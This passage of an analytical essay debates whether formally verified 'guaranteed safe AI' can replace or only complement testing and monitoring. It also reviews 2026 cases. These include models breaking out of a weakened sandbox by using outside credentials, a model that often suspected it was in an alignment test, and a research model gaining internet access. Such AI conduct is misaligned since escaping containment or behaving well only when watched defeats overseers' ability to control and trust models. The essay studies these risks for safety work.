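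Among the domains that science understands well, she excludes *chaotic* ones, in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the result. She also excludes those where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 10% chance of running a heater in a given hour. If they decide independently, the number of heaters running will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and a verifier can use that range. But it can't do much with a system whose outcome depends on whether one particular operator believes a forged phone call.

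These limits would confine safety to separate domains. Ammann replies that a general workflow could produce many narrow applications, each with its own world model and specification. Some would matter beyond their own domain, because secure power and water supplies give people time to deal with other dangers.

In 2025 she also hoped that proofs would help rivals cooperate. Two countries might agree to limit the computing power they use to train an AI, and each could then prove that it had kept to the limit, possibly without revealing anything else about its work. An assurance based on evaluations would be harder to trust unless both sides shared commercial and strategic secrets. Dalrymple's private evidence about wisdom cannot reassure a rival in this way. But a proof of compliance is useful only once countries have agreed on a limit, and it gives them no reason to agree to one.

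By May 2026, in the programme's second thesis, Ammann thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely and made societal resilience the aim. She starts from the fact that AI writes software much faster than people can check it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She wants tools that let a small team of people direct and audit many AI agents at once, so that critical systems become harder to attack whether or not anyone regulates the attackers.

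The thesis includes a good deal of work besides proof. As computers take over the proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann wants better ways for people to examine these. The programme also covers runtime monitoring, oversight of research that moves faster than people can follow, and methods for finding out what risks the affected public would accept.

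For Ammann, the question that Dalrymple has largely answered for himself is still open. She plans to keep watching whether alignment methods still work as AI advances, and whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will remain steerable until 2030. If he is right, her tools would be more productive because well-behaved AIs would help more with the modelling. If he is wrong, a proof-checker can still reject a flawed firewall from a hostile AI, but his coalition would be much more vulnerable because it depends on having enough good members.

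Neither of them uses the labels (a) to (d), but their recent statements fit the four claims like this:

| Claim | Dalrymple in 2026 | Ammann in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Only proof yields a guarantee | Yes | Yes, with convergent estimates as a borderline case |
| (b) Any safe system must include proof | No, because he expects training to make many AIs safe enough | No, though she thinks today's other methods are likely to be insufficient for a certain range of AIs |
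| (c) Proof alone is enough | No, because proofs do not prevent wars or competition for land | No, because the world model may be wrong and many risks are outside the method's scope |
| (d) Other methods deserve little or no effort | No, because most of his advice is now about training | No, because her programme includes oversight and monitoring, and she wants a portfolio |

Dalrymple's entry for (a) rests on one exchange. Labenz asked whether people who were really trying to make sure they survived would have to keep superintelligence in a box and let it answer only a narrow range of questions, with no leeway. "Exactly, yes," Dalrymple replied. His standard for being sure is therefore much the same as in 2022, but he no longer expects the world to wait until AI can meet it.

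## Whether the concessions undercut the case against empirical methods

Every advocate discussed so far accepts some role for testing, oversight and monitoring. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author the 2024 joint paper, thinks this is hard to reconcile with the rest of what they say. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but objects to papers that "substantially over-claim".

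Hatfield-Dodds put the complaint most sharply in a 2025 comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He wrote that when advocates discuss feasibility, they say the approach suits closed domains that people understand well, which excludes natural language. When they discuss importance, they say current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He added that they call the approach a complement to current practice, but then call current practice irresponsible and inadequate.

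The strongest form of the charge is that no system is both feasible to prove safe and important to prove safe. Engineers have run power grids for a century, so they can write a world model of one, but they also already have other ways to keep it safe. People worry more about chatbots, and nobody can specify what safety means for them. If proof is feasible only where people can manage without it, advocates are using systems like grids to show that proof is plausible and systems like chatbots to show that it is urgent.

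Hatfield-Dodds adds that the conflicting statements often come from different advocates, though he finds this no less frustrating. Sometimes the same advocate makes them. In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber published a list of 14 projects, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, which opens with a forecast of superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. In the discussion below it, Omohundro proposed formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets, so that people could be confident that future institutions implemented them. A reader replied that this was a much lower ambition, would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, and could hardly be an alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro answered that the ambition was low only for the first stage, and that without unbreakable hardware, for example, nobody could build contracts that everyone trusts. His answer removes the inconsistency, but the urgent part of his case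 then depends on later stages that nobody has shown to be feasible.

Ammann's account of the method's range suggests a better answer, which is that the feasibility of proof depends on the task and its importance depends on the AI performing it. If an AI capable of hacking its way out of a data centre were put to work balancing a power grid from behind a gatekeeper, proof would be feasible because engineers understand the grid, and important because nobody should trust the AI. Both halves of the advocates' case would then be true of one system. This answer is sound but narrow, because companies want such an AI mainly for programming, research and conversation. Proof is becoming practical for some of the programming, but Ammann herself rules it out for conversation.

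The complaint that it is inconsistent to complement a practice one has called inadequate is weaker. A hospital that calls its smoke alarms inadequate and installs sprinklers can sensibly keep the alarms, and would contradict itself only if it had called them worthless.

David Manheim, who defended the approach in the comments on Dickson's essay, blames critics for some of the confusion. He thought Dickson's criticism of the "more extreme claims" in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper was somewhat reasonable, if uncharitable, but that Dickson had then treated the 2024 proposal as essentially the same. Manheim is clearly right on one point. Dickson had attributed a promise of zero failures to most advocates, but another commenter, Martinez Suñe, pointed out that the 2024 paper requires only a quantified bound on the probability of failure.

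Hatfield-Dodds is harder to fault on these grounds because his talk deals with the two papers separately. The two positions also don't divide neatly by date. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose abstract promises an argument for "necessity", and Omohundro wrote in 2025 that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods. Ammann warns that her reply does not represent everyone who co-authored the paper.

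### Ten thousand dollars on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds also wanted a demonstration. One of the 14 projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it, and he offered to bet that nobody would try to make one, or that anyone who tried would fail. He offered a similar bet against a library of provable bounds for machine-learning methods, because graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order and so can give slightly different results. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he thought the projects should happen, not that they would. One of the 2024 paper's co-authors took the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

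Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design, proved that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers get to study it in advance. If such locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

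The bet's first deadline, 31 December 2026, has not passed, so the bet is not yet settled. The odds are weak evidence of how confident the other side was, because a person who risks $1,000 to win $10,000 comes out ahead on average if the chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, ignoring the charity clause.

In his 2025 comment, Hatfield-Dodds still called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose. Another commenter found this unfair because the joint paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the approach. The word no longer fits verified software, now that AI agents can prove most of the specifications in real software projects. It may still fit physical devices, which the lock was meant to test.

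A proof alone cannot win the bet, because lock-pickers who have studied the design must also try to pick the lock and fail. One reader warned that much of the difficulty is in defining "pick", since any definition will have holes that its writers did not anticipate. For example, a custom-made tool might open the lock in a way nobody had thought to model. So a backer of the provable approach agreed that failed attacks would be good evidence that a proof meant what it seemed to mean. Both sides expected such attacks, a form of red-teaming, to provide assurance.

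In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that the way to high assurance was to extend current techniques, with experiments alongside formal verification. The co-author replied that the 2024 paper endorsed this, and quoted its statement that GS AI "may not be the only route" to guarantees. But the other route in that passage is to prove things about interpretable policies. The co-author should have quoted the paper's call for a portfolio instead. Outsiders will also mistake concessions about proof for concessions about experiments, since even a co-author did.

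### Slices and links

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, commented that "guaranteed" is a misnomer if GS AI is only a few slices of Swiss cheese. Ammann asked what the case for this was and wrote that it "doesn't match how I think of it". Dougherty was surprised, because her post says that GS AI is no panacea, and he thinks anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. Another commenter suggested that they were talking about different things, since GS AI itself might not be Swiss cheese even if the whole portfolio of safety methods is.

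A little arithmetic supports that suggestion. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangers, and any one of them is enough to stop a danger. All three miss only 1 danger in 1,000. Now suppose the world model, the specification and the verifier each have a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. A sound guarantee needs all three to be right, so the chance that something is wrong is

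$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

One safeguard can catch a failure that another misses, but GS AI needs all its components to work, so each added component is another way for it to fail. Ammann is therefore right about the core design. Dougherty is right about a deployed system, because a runtime monitor and a backup controller can catch failures that the proof doesn't prevent. Ammann's own post calls them "additional layers of defence".

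In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty (2025) distinguishes two gaps an attacker can exploit. The first is between the specification and the implementation, when the software does not do what the specification requires. The second is between the specification and the world, when the specification is wrong about what people need or how things work. A proof can close only the first, so Dougherty says a single module can be solid cheddar while the overall strategy remains Swiss cheese. For example, an AI proven to meet its specification might still leak a message through a *side channel* that the specification does not cover, such as the time it takes to answer.

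He also writes that earlier position papers "caused problems by taking the opposite stance". In a footnote, he reports an email in which Omohundro said he would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace defence in depth. This is second-hand, but it fits the 2024 list of projects, which includes formalising every branch of engineering and grounding it in fundamental physics.

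Here the advocates disagree about empirical methods. Monitoring would add almost nothing if Omohundro could make the chance of a wrong world model nearly zero, as the battery's formula showed. If nobody can, people's safety will depend in large part on monitoring.

Omohundro's preference makes more sense against an intelligent attacker than against a hazard like bad weather. Suppose each of the three safeguards stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, so 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. An attacker who can think of 10,000 attacks should expect about 10 to work, and needs only one. But the same attacker would also search for mistakes in the world model, so Omohundro would have to remove nearly all of those mistakes. That would be hard because people are still learning basic facts about many of the things they need to model.

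### No guarantee, or no assurance

A person can believe that tests give no guarantee, yet still run them every day and rely on them for part of their confidence. Only the stronger claim, that tests give no assurance, would commit that person to treating a clean result as worthless.

Tegmark and Omohundro cannot hold the second view, because they regard passing evaluations as necessary for safety. Suppose people think that an AI is as likely to be safe as unsafe, that every safe AI would pass a certain test, and that the test catches 60% of unsafe ones. If the AI passes, the probability that it is safe rises to

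$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 71\%$$

Perhaps most unsafe AIs would recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 1% of them. A pass would then raise the probability that an AI is safe from 50% to 50.3%. That is a very small gain for the work of testing, but it is still above zero. A pass is uninformative only if the test never catches an unsafe AI, and in that case nobody has a reason to require it.

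Most of the advocates' claims fall between the two extremes. As the table shows, they deny that tests give *enough* assurance for a certain kind of AI.

| Statement | What it denies | To which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro: proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" | A guarantee | AGI |
| Bengio and colleagues: evaluations that find nothing do not provide "any form of safety guarantee" | A guarantee | Advanced AI |
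| Ammann: evaluations cannot provide "rigorous, quantifiable safety guarantees" | A guarantee | Advanced AI |
| Dalrymple and colleagues: evaluations are "likely to be inadequate" | Enough assurance | Systems that face an adversary |
| Ammann: current methods are "likely insufficient" | Enough assurance | AI too dangerous for people to deal with directly |
| Dalrymple in 2024: current techniques "cannot be relied upon to ensure safety, even in combination" | Enough assurance | Highly capable AI |
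| Tegmark and Omohundro: an adversary can easily manipulate belief and evidence | Almost all assurance | Malicious superhuman AI |
| Omohundro: alignment and red-teaming "do nothing to address" open models | Any protection | Models that others download and alter |

Only the claims in the last two rows come close to "no assurance", and neither fully amounts to it. Omohundro calls alignment research and red-teaming "very interesting and valuable" in the same sentence. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim cannot be literally true of all evidence, because their own design depends on sensor readings.

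The advocates' concessions do little to weaken what they mostly claim, because a person can think red-teaming finds important flaws and still consider it too weak a basis for switching on a superhuman AI.

Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies better to how some advocates argue that empirical methods are "inadequate". They point out that tests give no guarantee and conclude that tests do not give enough assurance. That conclusion requires a premise about how much assurance is enough. Without one, the same argument would count against proof, since nobody has an unconditional guarantee about a power grid or a lock. Ammann argues more carefully, writing that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that it is not clear that GS AI needs more of them, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

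Somebody has to make that comparison for each system, since the result can differ between a program that adds numbers and a car in traffic. Hatfield-Dodds would rather skip the formal world model in many cases. He suggests listing the outcomes people fear and asking directly why each would or would not happen.

### What will be ready in time

Even if only proof can guarantee safety, it may not be the best method to fund, because people can use only methods that are ready. So although the advocates' support for a portfolio may look like their most damaging concession, it may be consistent with their case against empirical methods.

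Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if nobody does anything. Better tests would cut this to 10% and are certain to be ready. Proof would cut it to 1%, but might arrive too late to help at all. If the chance that proof is ready in time is $q$, the risk from relying on proof alone is

$$q \times 1\% + (1-q) \times 20\%$$

This is lower than 10% only if $q$ is above 10/19, or about 53%. Suppose $q$ is 20% if the dangerous AI arrives in three years and 80% if it arrives in ten. The table also shows the average for somebody who thinks the two dates are equally likely.

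| What people fund | Risk if AI arrives in 3 years | Risk if it arrives in 10 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Proof only | 16.2% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Both, using proof if it is ready | 8.2% | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Proof could achieve by far the best result, but it ranks below testing for the early deadline and slightly below it on average. Funding both is best at either date, although the last row assumes enough money to pay for each in full. If splitting the budget halved the chance that proof would be ready and left tests able to cut the risk only to 12%, the average for both would be 9.25%, only a little better than tests alone.

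An advocate can therefore say, without contradiction, that only proof gives a guarantee and that the next grant should go to tests. Dalrymple reasoned in a similar way when he stopped expecting proof to arrive in time, though he turned mainly to training rather than tests. But if tests did not reduce the risk, the last row of the calculation would be identical to the one above it, so anyone who recommends the portfolio for this reason has to accept that tests make people safer.

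Nobody can measure $q$, and the 2024 discussion of the 14 projects shows how widely estimates can differ. Omohundro and Goldhaber advised preparing for future AI tools instead of building much with the tools of the day. They wrote that a team might need a year to build a safe industrial controller in 2024, but that in two years an AI might write a verified one in an afternoon. A reader with experience in cryptography replied that cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler security properties. Both were partly right, because AI now writes proofs quickly and cheaply but people still have to check the specifications by hand.

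Proof must also be in use by the deadline. Omohundro and Goldhaber thought that governments and companies might not demand provably secure infrastructure until an AI-powered attack had done serious damage, so they wanted detailed plans ready by then. That is sensible, but a plan that takes effect after the first disaster cannot prevent it, so other methods would have to protect people until then.

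### Three cases from 2026

Recent practice at the leading AI companies is a better test of "no assurance" and "not enough assurance" than invented figures.

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the claim was correct. Outside reviewers therefore reached a favourable judgement about some of the most capable AI in the world without a proof, which is hard to reconcile with the view that empirical methods give no assurance.

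But METR's confidence rested mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That kind of assurance weakens as models become more capable. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a worry that the catch rate is low, which would make a passed test weaker evidence of safety. METR specialises in empirical evaluation, yet its position here is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues say about adversarial settings.

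METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports Ammann's point that rivals will find it hard to trust assurances based on evaluations unless companies share sensitive material. A proof that anyone can check would avoid part of this problem, though nobody knows how to prove that misalignment is absent.

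The second case concerns how to interpret a good test result. Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to improve greatly on Mythos 5 when Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

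If a model with that habit behaved perfectly in 1,000 tests, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3%. Counting only the 40 tests in which it had not considered that it might be in a test would raise the bound to 7.5%. Even that figure is generous, because a model might suspect a test without showing it, and the 40 tests would not be a random sample of real use.

The institute's figure does not show that the model would behave worse outside a test, because a model could suspect a test every time and still act well. But testers cannot easily use test results to tell such a model from one that acts well only when it suspects a test, and Anthropic itself says that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% therefore gives some assurance about behaviour under test conditions, but how much it gives about behaviour elsewhere is unknown. Dalrymple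 and colleagues had described this problem two years earlier.

OpenAI is the third case. In early 2025, Ammann understood the leading laboratories' plan for highly dangerous AI to be, roughly, that they would know better what to do by the time it arrived. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The announcement followed an eleven-day pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

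Adopting safety cases gives no assurance about any particular model, because each case is only as good as its evidence. Some of the evidence OpenAI could use concerns containment rather than the AI's character. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A drill can confirm the 35 seconds, but not that this is fast enough. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 in that time.

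Martinez Suñe, who does not expect any single agenda to solve AI safety, had proposed safety cases as a way to combine methods that had developed mostly in isolation. In containment, for example, engineers might prove that a program never passes a message from the training cluster to the internet, since this is a narrow claim about software. The proof could replace much of the evidence from attempted escapes. OpenAI would still need inspections, alarms and people who try to break out, because the proof would not cover a technician who plugs in the wrong cable or a side channel that nobody had modelled.
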